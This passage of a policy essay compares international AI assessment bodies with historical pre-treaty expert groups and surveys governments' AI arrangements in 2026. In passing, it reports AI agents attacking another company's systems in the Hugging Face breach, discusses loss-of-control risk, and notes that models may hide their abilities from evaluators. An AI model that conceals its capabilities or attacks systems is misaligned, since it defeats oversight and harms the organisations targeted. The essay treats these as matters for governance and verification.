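| Who picks the authors? | The chair, whom the UK appointed | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | A scientific bureau, mostly from governments' nominees |
| Who can change the text? | The writers | The members | The authors, and governments in the summary |
| How do they record disagreement? | Ranges and gaps in the text | A general statement that consensus is broad | Fixed terms for confidence, and governments' objections on request |
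| How often do they report? | About once a year, with updates | Once a year, with briefs in between | Every six to seven years |

### What does government approval buy?

A government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign scientists. Diplomats from oil exporters and low-lying islands have to agree on the wording, so they argue about the science before they negotiate over emissions.

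One drawback is that approval takes time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. A six-year cycle would be too slow for AI. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it would double 18 times between assessments.

Approval can also weaken the findings. In 2014, governments meeting in Berlin to approve an IPCC summary removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some feared rivals would use the groups against them in climate talks. The figures survived in the scientists' longer report, which far fewer people read. Approval doesn't guarantee acceptance either. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait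 refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the same report.

The AI groups are much faster. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. In September it released a brief on the Hugging Face breach, about two months after the attack. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It seems unlikely that the United States and China would both approve that sentence, especially within two months.

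Publishing quickly also has drawbacks. The panel released the brief in an "advance unedited version", and the Council on Foreign Relations points out that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The Safety Report has also had updates between editions. In October 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) updated the first edition's account of capabilities, and a month later an update by Bengio and colleagues did the same for safeguards. A government drafting a rule can use such updates as early warnings, but it should check whether the next full report still supports them.

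### The advice of 2024, and what governments built

In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues argued that no single process could lead the world to agreement on AI's risks. Governments have to be involved for an assessment to be politically legitimate, but involving them takes time and undermines the independence that scientific rigour needs. The paper therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with member states deeply involved, as they are in the IPCC's climate assessments. Independent scientists outside the UN would write a narrower one every year on the risks of advanced AI. The two groups could share experts, but they should stay separate enough that diplomacy doesn't slow the scientists down.

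Governments followed half of this advice. The Safety Report is the independent annual report that Pouget and colleagues wanted. Bengio and colleagues narrowed it in 2026 by dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel. The UN panel covers many subjects, as Pouget and colleagues advised, but its members report every year and without government approval. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, written by a negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

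As a result, neither produces findings that governments have approved. The closest substitute is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel presents its findings there and governments discuss them, but nobody has to accept them. The next session will be in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026).

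The UN was probably right not to require every government's agreement for a first report, because the United States didn't want the panel and could have blocked any sentence. But Pouget and colleagues had a good reason for involving governments, since a state can easily ignore a finding it took no part in.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise before the panel existed. Experts would write the annual report, and an advisory council could review it and add footnotes. If governments sat on that council, they would have to state their objections publicly, next to the finding, and the finding would stay in the report. Treaty negotiators could go further on the few facts that a treaty depends on by asking the states joining it to approve one sentence, such as "some AI models can take over a well-secured company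 network without human help", and leaving the rest to the scientists.

### What did the UN panel find about governments' ability to assess AI?

The panel's preliminary report suggests that governments are poorly placed to judge frontier models for themselves. The companies being evaluated design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. The panel concludes that without standardised independent assessment, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It calls the institutions that could assess capabilities and risks independently "embryonic". Even in rich countries, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up.

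Nearly every country also has to assess models built in other countries. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, institutions in China 35, and institutions in the rest of the world 13. The panel cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that take no part in the main international discussions on AI governance. Many of these countries will use the models without a say in how the models are tested.

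Even governments with good testers lack some tools. Researchers can train a program to read a model's internal activity and predict whether the model is being honest, but doing this for closed models requires deeper access than outsiders usually get. Like Singapore's institute, the panel wants tests to cover the whole system in use. It adds that testing a single agent can't reveal what happens when many agents interact.

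The panel can't yet draw confident conclusions about whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy, what will happen to jobs, or how well existing rules on AI work. It reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use biological agents, but considers the extent of the risk poorly understood. A legislator would need an estimate of that risk to set a risk threshold for biological misuse.

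Military AI is missing because the Assembly limited the panel to the non-military domain. Even with good data, the panel couldn't assess military uses. Negotiators of a treaty covering armed forces' use of AI for hacking would need another group of experts.

### Do two reports count as two opinions?

Critics of having two bodies can point to how much they overlap. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two more UN panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and a third, Balaraman Ravindran, was India's nominee to the first edition's advisory panel. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report for some of its central claims, including the one about developer goodwill and the evidence dilemma.

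Sharing experts is defensible because the two groups have different jobs. The Safety Report deals with risks at the frontier, while the UN panel also covers schools, health care, languages and child safety. Sharing also helps them avoid repeating each other's work, which is why Pouget and colleagues recommended some of it. The overlap becomes a problem only if a government treats agreement between the reports as independent confirmation. When the UN panel supports a claim by citing the Safety Report, readers should look up the original study and count it once.

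### Independent of whom?

*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the panel has not made clear how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. Part of the problem is that the UN General Assembly could not agree on detailed rules, which left the panel without a defined procedure. UN Secretary-General Guterres told the members at their first meeting that they would set their own working methods within a few months.

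Company influence on the panel is a reasonable concern. The Council on Foreign Relations counts four of the 40 members whose main job is at a large American technology firm, and one of the two Chinese members founded Alibaba Cloud. Excluding such people would reduce the bias but also remove knowledge that few academics have, so disclosure is a better remedy. A July 2025 draft of the panel's terms (United Nations, 2025) required every candidate to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. Publishing those declarations in full would let readers judge the conflicts for themselves.

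The panel's funding and staffing raise similar questions. Its donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, so a body meant to serve every country relies mostly on rich governments for money. Many governments did not want the UN's technology office to run the secretariat, but the office coordinates it anyway. One sensible protection is that the staff who help edit the panel's drafts answer to the panel on content and to the UN University only on administrative matters.

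In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) makes the deeper criticism that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is a political choice. The IPCC has the same problem and handles it by letting governments help frame the questions. The UN panel has said it is ready to take on tasks set by member states. Governments could use that offer to choose the questions without influencing the answers.

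### Evidence that stays inside companies

Both groups summarise existing research. This works well for a subject like climate change, where thousands of scientists outside the oil companies can measure temperatures. But much of the important evidence about frontier AI is in developers' logs, internal tests and unreleased models. A panel that waits for published work may describe last year's models accurately but miss what unreleased models can do.

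The brief on the Hugging Face breach is a partial answer. Once the incident was public, the panel could compare it with earlier research and separate what had happened from what might happen with more capable agents. The panel could do this only because the agents had attacked another company's systems. If they had misbehaved entirely inside OpenAI, the panel would have depended on OpenAI to disclose it.

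The panel has no power to demand documents, and giving it that power would probably increase American opposition. National AI institutes already see some unpublished evidence. They could give the panel short statements of what they found and how confident they are, leaving out details that would help an attacker or a competitor. The panel would have to take these statements partly on trust, and should say so wherever it relies on one.

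### The United States votes no

The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". American opposition matters more than any other country's would, because the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. The United States also isn't listed among the countries that nominated advisers to the 2026 Safety Report.

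Supporters can reply that the United States allowed the resolution creating the panel to pass by consensus, and that two American professors are members. American opposition doesn't stop the panel from publishing, but it will give the panel's findings less weight in any agreement that needs an American signature. Lovelace objected mainly to the UN having a role in governing AI, so American negotiators could accept the same facts if they came from their own testing centre or from an expert group that the parties to a treaty had appointed.

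### Can a consensus hide a disaster?

A large group that has to agree on a text tends to keep what everyone can support and leave out what only some members fear. The IPCC's 2007 report projected that sea levels would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range excluded rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because the authors found no adequate basis in published research for estimating them. The 2013 report raised the top of the range to 82 centimetres, partly because it included some of those changes. The 2007 report mentioned the omission, but planners who used only its numbers would have prepared for too little sea-level rise.

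Both AI groups include severe risks. In its September brief, the UN panel did not predict a severe loss of control over AI, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. That is a fair way to describe a danger nobody can measure, but a government can't tell from it whether most members think the danger is remote or a few think it is close.

The difference can determine whether a safeguard looks worthwhile. Suppose 30 of the 40 members put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and the other ten put it at 10%. The typical member's estimate is 0.1%, while the average of all 40 is about 2.6%. If the catastrophe would do 100 units of harm and a safeguard that prevents it costs 1 unit, the expected harm is 0.1 units on the typical estimate and 2.6 on the average. The safeguard therefore looks worthwhile only if governments use the average, but the statement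 "most experts consider the risk low" would be true whichever figure they used.

The average isn't necessarily the right figure, since the ten could be wrong. The panel could ask each member privately for an estimate and publish all 40 estimates without names, along with the main reasons for the highest and lowest. Governments would then know that the group was split and could question the worried minority before deciding how much a safeguard was worth.

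## What happened when experts worked before treaties in the past?

Expert groups did preparatory work for several treaties, with very different results. Seismologists tested a monitoring system together for two decades, which gave the 1996 nuclear test ban a network that works. A review of ways to check for biological weapons led to a protocol that collapsed. The experts usually agreed on a report, but the outcome depended on whether governments wanted a treaty and how they dealt with later evidence.

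### The 1958 conference on detecting nuclear tests

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and the UK were discussing a ban on nuclear tests. Before signing one, the Americans wanted a way to detect violations. President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of scientists, calling such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains that the Soviets took this to mean the meeting was a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

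Scientists from eight countries, four on each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. They worked under instructions. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified, describes how the Soviet team delayed for several weeks an agreement on using aircraft to collect radioactive debris, apparently while waiting for orders from home.

Underground tests were the hardest problem, because earthquakes also send seismic waves through the Earth. The experts accepted only one way to tell the two apart. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, it first moves down at some stations. The Americans calculated that identifying explosions as small as one kiloton (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT) by this method would require about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviets proposed about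 100. The two sides then raised the minimum size to five kilotons, and the Soviets accepted the West's figure of 160 to 170 stations. This system would correctly identify 90% of events of that size. It would leave 20 unexplained events a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one, and the experts couldn't agree on who would decide whether to inspect them.

All of this relied on data from a single underground explosion of 1.7 kilotons. The United States carried out more underground tests in October, and in January 1959 its negotiators told the Soviets that the system would reach 90% only at about 20 kilotons. An American physicist then calculated that setting off a bomb in a large cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. The experts had not discussed this kind of cheating. The Soviets refused to consider the new test data, saying that the Americans had used different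 seismometers than the conference had specified.

The three-power talks ended in January 1962, according to UNODA's *The period of the conference on the discontinuance of Nuclear Weapon tests* (1970). The treaty that followed in 1963 banned tests in the air, under water and in space, but not underground. States carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

The pessimistic forecasts of 1959 were less accurate than the optimistic ones of 1958. A US Air Force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the number was about zero. Richards and Zavales estimate that the network proposed in 1958 would have been about ten times better than the one the United States was asking for in 1963.

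A limit that looks fair can rest on a large error. In 1960 the Americans proposed a ban on underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. They related magnitude m to explosive yield Y, in kilotons, by m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y, which put the limit at about 19 kilotons. Later data for the American test site in Nevada gave m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, or about 10 kilotons. At the main Soviet site, where the rock was different, the relation was m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, or only 2.5 kilotons. The same limit would have restricted the Soviets about four times as tightly as the Americans. AI test scores could mislead negotiators in the same way if the same score reflected different levels of capability in different kinds of model.

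According to Richards and Zavales, much of the trouble arose because technical experts ended up judging whether a detection system was good enough, which is a political question. The conference also set no procedure for handling new data, so each side could accept or reject later results as it liked.

### Twenty years of trials

On 22 July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to consider how countries could work together to detect and identify seismic events, but did not ask it whether a test ban was desirable. According to Console in *The GSE Story*, the group's task was to specify a system with three parts: a global network of stations, links for exchanging data quickly, and centres to process the data.

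Governments nominated the members, who decided by consensus. More than 50 countries took part over the two decades, including the United States and the Soviet Union. A progress report to the Conference on Disarmament lists 32 countries that had presented national research, among them Kenya, Peru and Zambia.

The group tested its designs in three trials. In 1984 it ran a worldwide trial of exchanging seismic data. In 1987 it agreed on a larger one, in which countries would share full recordings as well as summary measurements, and it reported the results in 1992. The third trial began in 1995, while governments were negotiating the ban, and tested a system running much as it would under a treaty.

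The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 170 seismic stations, 50 that send data continuously and 120 that supply it on request. The experts had the same number in mind in 1958, though the technology had changed completely by 1996. The treaty also uses three other methods, which detect sound in the sea, pressure waves in the air and radioactive particles. Ringdal (1996) considered seismic monitoring the most developed of the four and gave the group much of the credit. Since the group dealt only with seismic events, this is some evidence that its trials helped. However, seismology also had a head start, because the setback of 1959 had led the US government to spend far more on it than the previous $0.7 million a year.

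Technical success didn't guarantee political success. In August 1996 India blocked the treaty at the Geneva conference, where decisions need consensus, so its supporters had to take it to the UN General Assembly for a majority vote. NORSAR's *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* explains that the treaty is not formally in force because some of the required states have not ratified it. More than 300 monitoring stations of all four kinds operate anyway. The group's work didn't make governments want a ban, but it lasted because it was ready when the Cold War ended and they wanted one.

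### Twenty-one ways to check for biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no system for checking that states comply. After the 1991 Gulf War drew attention to Iraq's biological weapons programme, the convention's members asked a group of government experts, VEREX, to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". Any member state could send experts. The group met four times between March 1992 and September 1993, for about two weeks each time.

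VEREX's *Report* (1993) covers 21 measures, including satellite surveillance, declarations by governments, interviews, sampling and medical examinations. The group judged each by criteria such as how much information it would provide, its cost and whether it would expose commercial secrets. It found that no single measure could reliably distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, a basic difficulty in biology because a vaccine factory and a weapons programme can use the same microbes and equipment. Some combinations, such as declarations backed by inspections, looked more useful, but VEREX had no mandate to propose a complete system.

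Nearly all the work was on paper. The main exceptions were two trial inspections. The Netherlands and Canada inspected a large vaccine plant, and the UK inspected a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The three countries reported that the inspections had not compromised commercial secrets, but the group still wanted more work on protecting those secrets.

VEREX concluded by consensus that some of the measures would strengthen the convention. Governments with very different aims could accept this conclusion because it didn't specify which measures would help or by how much. In 1994 they set up another group to draft a legally binding protocol. Dando and Whitby (2024) reproduce its mandate, which called for measures that were reliable but as non-intrusive as possible. The drafters spent much of the next six years trying to reconcile those two aims.

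The new group held 24 sessions from 1995 to 2001. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) reports that the group's last draft still had more than 1,000 passages in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The chair offered a compromise text, but the United States rejected it in mid-2001, arguing that the arrangement would be ineffective. The United States also wanted to protect information about its biological defences, and American drug and biotechnology companies feared that inspectors would steal commercial secrets. Two trial inspections in other countries had evidently not reassured them.

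Revill and colleagues quote a former UN weapons inspector, Nikita Smidovich, who thought chemical companies had accepted inspections under the separate chemical weapons treaty partly out of "historical guilt", which biotechnology companies did not feel. Revill and colleagues would like governments to repeat the VEREX exercise with modern technology and a wider range of experts, but they warn that better tools will be of little use unless states also agree how to raise and investigate an accusation.

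### Signing first and tightening later

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, before much of the expert work was done. A 1985 framework treaty had committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits, and they aimed to agree on a protocol with limits in 1987. In May 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. When governments signed the protocol on 16 September 1987, researchers were still debating whether chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans) or natural air movements caused the loss. Two weeks later, an aircraft expedition over Antarctica announced its first findings, which pointed strongly to chlorine from CFCs.

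The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998–99, a smaller cut than many scientists wanted. But from 1990 the parties had to reassess the limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics of alternatives. Scientists and technical specialists write these reports, and governments do not approve them line by line as they do the IPCC's summaries.

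The parties can tighten the limit on a chemical that the treaty already covers without negotiating or ratifying a new treaty. They try for consensus first. Under the original rules, if that failed, a two-thirds majority was enough, provided it represented at least half of the parties' total consumption. The decision then bound every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

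In 1990 the parties agreed to end the use of CFCs in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The ban began two and a half years before the original protocol would have required those countries to halve their use. The panels helped by showing that the damage was worse than expected and that substitutes were available. It also helped that fairly few companies made CFCs, that governments could count the tons they produced, and that the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

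### The talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. In 2016 they set up a group of governmental experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked it to write, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group could therefore work out what an agreement might contain, but not decide whether it would be legally binding.

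The members were government delegations with legal, military and technical advisers. They met formally for 30 days over three years and spent most of that time on the wording of a draft. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon by its ability to "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The final report, adopted on 4 September 2026, also covers human control, ways to reduce risk, and accountability. At a preparatory meeting, Austria said that a few delegations had brought in far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to a machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

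In November, the convention's members met to decide what to do with the report. A month earlier, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But any one of the convention's 128 members can block a decision, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". On 21 November the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. The experts may recommend making it a binding protocol, but no member has promised to accept one.

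Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, rightly complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*). But the delegations weren't mainly waiting for facts. The countries developing autonomous weapons want to remain free to do so, and a better definition or another study is unlikely to change that.

### Trials, deadlines and instructions

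| | Practical work | Who directed the experts? | When was most of the analysis done? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts | Data from one underground explosion | Governments | Before a treaty | Partial ban in 1963 |
| Group of Scientific Experts | Three worldwide trials | Governments, with a technical mandate | Before and during negotiations | Monitoring system in use, treaty not in force |
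| VEREX | Two trial inspections | Governments | Before negotiations | Protocol failed |
| Ozone panels | Continuous measurement | The panels, on questions from governments | Largely after signature | Limits tightened repeatedly |
| Autonomous weapons | Drafting | Governments | Before any negotiation | Two more years of talks |

Trials seem to have been more useful than papers. A government can dispute a calculation for years, but its own staff know what a system can do once they have run a station and exchanged data with a rival's staff. The joint exercises of the Network of AI institutes are closer to the seismologists' trials than to VEREX, since they exposed faults that no review on paper would have found. But the seismologists were designing a system that a treaty could use, and the Network has no such goal.

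Deadlines helped experts finish reports but did not make governments agree. VEREX met its target of the end of 1993, and the autonomous weapons group adopted its report in the last week of its mandate. But governments missed the 2001 target for a protocol on biological weapons, and they will miss the 2026 deadline that UN Secretary-General António Guterres set for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The seismologists had no deadline. Their pace would have been far too slow for AI, but they could start again after each trial instead of defending a hurried conclusion.

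Experts who take instructions from their governments are slower and less frank, but their agreement carries more political weight. When the Soviet scientists accepted observers on flights over Soviet territory in 1958, Scoville rightly treated it as a concession by Moscow. The ozone scientists could state their findings without anyone's permission, but only the parties could change a limit. For AI, it would be sensible for independent experts to describe the capability and for government delegations to decide what to do about it, two jobs that the 1958 conference mixed.

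The ozone case is the best argument for signing before the evidence is complete. The United States and the Soviet Union considered a similar approach in 1960, when the Americans proposed a magnitude limit on underground nuclear tests, with joint research to lower it over time. The Soviets accepted both the limit and the research, but they also wanted a pause in all smaller tests and would not agree to a quota of inspections, and the talks stalled. A modest limit with a way to tighten it would probably have served both sides better than the unrestricted underground testing that followed. This approach suits rules that can start modest and be tightened later, as a review clause in an AI agreement could allow, but it would be little help against a single, irreversible harm.

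The 1958 conference discussed some ways a state might cheat, such as falsifying seismic records or shielding an explosion to suppress its radio signal. It did not consider muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, a theory that further dampened hopes of a treaty a few months later. Experts on AI verification should therefore search widely for ways to evade a test, including models hiding their abilities and companies submitting a weaker version than the one they use.

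### How does AI differ?

In the nuclear cases, governments owned the bombs and most of the data about them, so they could reach an agreement on nuclear tests without any company's cooperation. Frontier AI is built by private companies. An agreement on AI would depend on access to their models, and they could object to inspections much as American biotechnology companies did in 2001. If governments want AI developers' support, they should run trial inspections at the companies the rules would cover.

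AI also changes faster. New data undermined the 1958 system within five months, which was thought quick for seismology, where the Earth itself stays the same. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 64-fold during the two-year mandate on autonomous weapons. Some AI experts will therefore have to keep measuring throughout the talks and afterwards, as the ozone panels do, rather than hand negotiators one finished report.

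The hardest difference to overcome is that AI produces no physical signal like a seismic wave. Instruments in other countries detect an underground explosion whether or not the government responsible cooperates, but a new AI capability can appear on servers that look unchanged from outside. Power use and chip purchases may reveal a large data centre, but not what its models can do. In this respect AI is closer to biology, where the same equipment has both permitted and forbidden uses. VEREX's finding that no single measure is enough probably applies to AI too.

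AI assessors do have one advantage over the scientists of 1958, who had a single small underground explosion to work from and could not order another. Anyone with access to a model can repeat a test dozens of times in a few days, often for a few thousand dollars, and another country can run the same test to check the results. A shortage of data should be a smaller problem for AI than it was for the test ban, as long as assessors keep their access.

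### What can five cases not prove?

These cases are well known partly because of how they ended, so they can't show how often expert work before treaties succeeds. They don't include expert groups that led to nothing and were forgotten, or treaties that governments concluded without much expert help.

Five cases are also too few to separate one cause from another. The two with the best outcomes, the seismic trials and the ozone panels, had sustained measurement, and the other three did not. But a feature that occurs in two of five cases at random has a one in ten chance of occurring in exactly those two. With four unrelated features of this kind, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. Sustained measurement could also be a result of success, because governments are more willing to pay for it when they already want an agreement.

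The cases are also not independent, because the seismic trials built on research that the United States funded in response to the trouble in 1959. The failure of the first case therefore contributed to the success of the second. Assessments of a case can change over time, too. The Conference of Experts looked like a failure of science in 1963, but by the 1970s it looked like a fairly good design that politicians had abandoned too early.

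The Biological Weapons Convention itself would be a useful sixth case. Governments agreed it in 1972 without any verification system, and the Soviet Union then ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. That counts in favour of doing the technical work first, but a fair test would also need to include treaties that governments agreed without that work and still kept to.

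## How can countries with different priorities share the work?

Governments can share the work of assessing AI even if they have different reasons for doing it. For example, several might want to know whether a new model can break into an electricity company's network. An American official may want to protect the grid, a European one may be preparing a legal case, and a Kenyan one may be worried about a local utility. One good test would help all of them. They are more likely to disagree about which tests to run first, who sees the results and who gets access to the model.

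### What does each government want to know first?

The Trump administration mainly wants to know whether AI threatens American security and how close China is to catching up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled the AI talks with Beijing, called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. Even talks with China can serve the American aim by giving Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, according to former US officials cited in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

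China emphasises development and a larger role for its own forums. In July, President Xi Jinping called for fairer global rules on AI and objected to "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* reads as a rebuke of American policy. But Xi also told Trump in November that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a Chinese state news report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Chinese rules also require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values", according to Clingendael's *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026), so China checks for something that few other governments would want to test.

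The European Commission needs evidence it can use to enforce the AI Act. It has to show a developer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine, so a secret result from a foreign agency would be little help. Documented tests of the version sold in the EU would be much more useful. The EU also wants companies and researchers to take part in international talks. Its statement to the UN meeting in July, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), calls the involvement of "all relevant stakeholders" equally important.

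Middle powers such as the UK, Canada and France want influence and reliable access. Their worries grew on 12 June, when a US export-control decision led Anthropic to switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts* (Aerdts, 2026), the Dutch government confirmed to parliament that European users had lost access abruptly and had no say in the decision. Four days after the cut-off, two Dutch members of parliament proposed *Motie van de leden Klos en Dassen* (Klos and Dassen, 2026), a motion stating that access to AI must not depend on other countries' unilateral decisions. In a joint statement published in September, France and the Netherlands called for European action on developing and accessing frontier models (Government.nl, 2026).

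Some middle powers also want their own models. Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) publicised a plan for mid-sized economies to build advanced AI together, because countries without their own models or computing power would have to choose "between dependence and weakness". Global News reported that Canada is putting C$1.6 billion into the AI company Cohere. That may reduce Canada's dependence, but it gives the government a financial interest in a developer that its own institute might have to assess.

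Lower-income countries' priorities are harder to establish, partly because larger countries claim to speak for them. China's foreign ministry, for example, said its proposed AI organisation reflected "the aspirations of the Global South", according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). In September, Kenya's president signed a more specific request that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. A country that imports its AI needs to know how well the models work in its own languages, and the Network's exercises found that safeguards are often weaker outside English. Fraud or bad medical advice in Swahili may seem more urgent in Kenya than a future model's ability to design weapons, but Kenya also has banks and power stations that a foreign model could help someone attack.

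### What did governments set up in 2026?

On 16 July, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founders include China, Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). None of them belongs to the G7 or the EU.

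*Интеллектуальное большинство*, by the Russian analyst Anna Sytnik, describes how WAICO will work. Each member has one vote on its council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It plans to help align technical standards, but the treaty doesn't create a permanent, independent body of scientists to advise on them, and it doesn't limit how much money a single donor can give.

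WAICO has grown since July. It had 38 founding states by 12 August, and Russia's formal acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). In November, China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join, as UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reported. It is still unclear what WAICO will do about testing.

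On 21 September, the President of Finland published a call for control of frontier AI. It asks companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access to assess risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

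Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission initially signed the call. By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The call also leaves unclear who would make testing mandatory, because it addresses that request to companies, which can't pass laws. UN Secretary-General Guterres welcomed the call, and UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency.

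France, Japan and the UK did sign a later text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on 9 November, along with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta or xAI. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold risk assessments, stress-test results, benchmarking tools and red-teaming methods. A shared format would let a government without a testing institute compare models. But the declaration does not specify a host or starting date for the repository, so the signatories cannot be held to a deadline.

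The Paris text is weaker on testing than the September call. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could reasonably read that as permission to carry on as before. The companies might not have signed without this wording. They did accept one fairly demanding commitment, to have ways of shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use.

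The United States and China have their own arrangement. After Trump and Xi met in September, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what Trump calls "super intelligence", and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

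Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Reports of the summit mention no exchange of testing methods.

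The dialogue has only two members, but by the UN panel's figures they produced 88% of the world's notable models in 2025. It is also the only one of the four arrangements the US government has joined.

### Four designs

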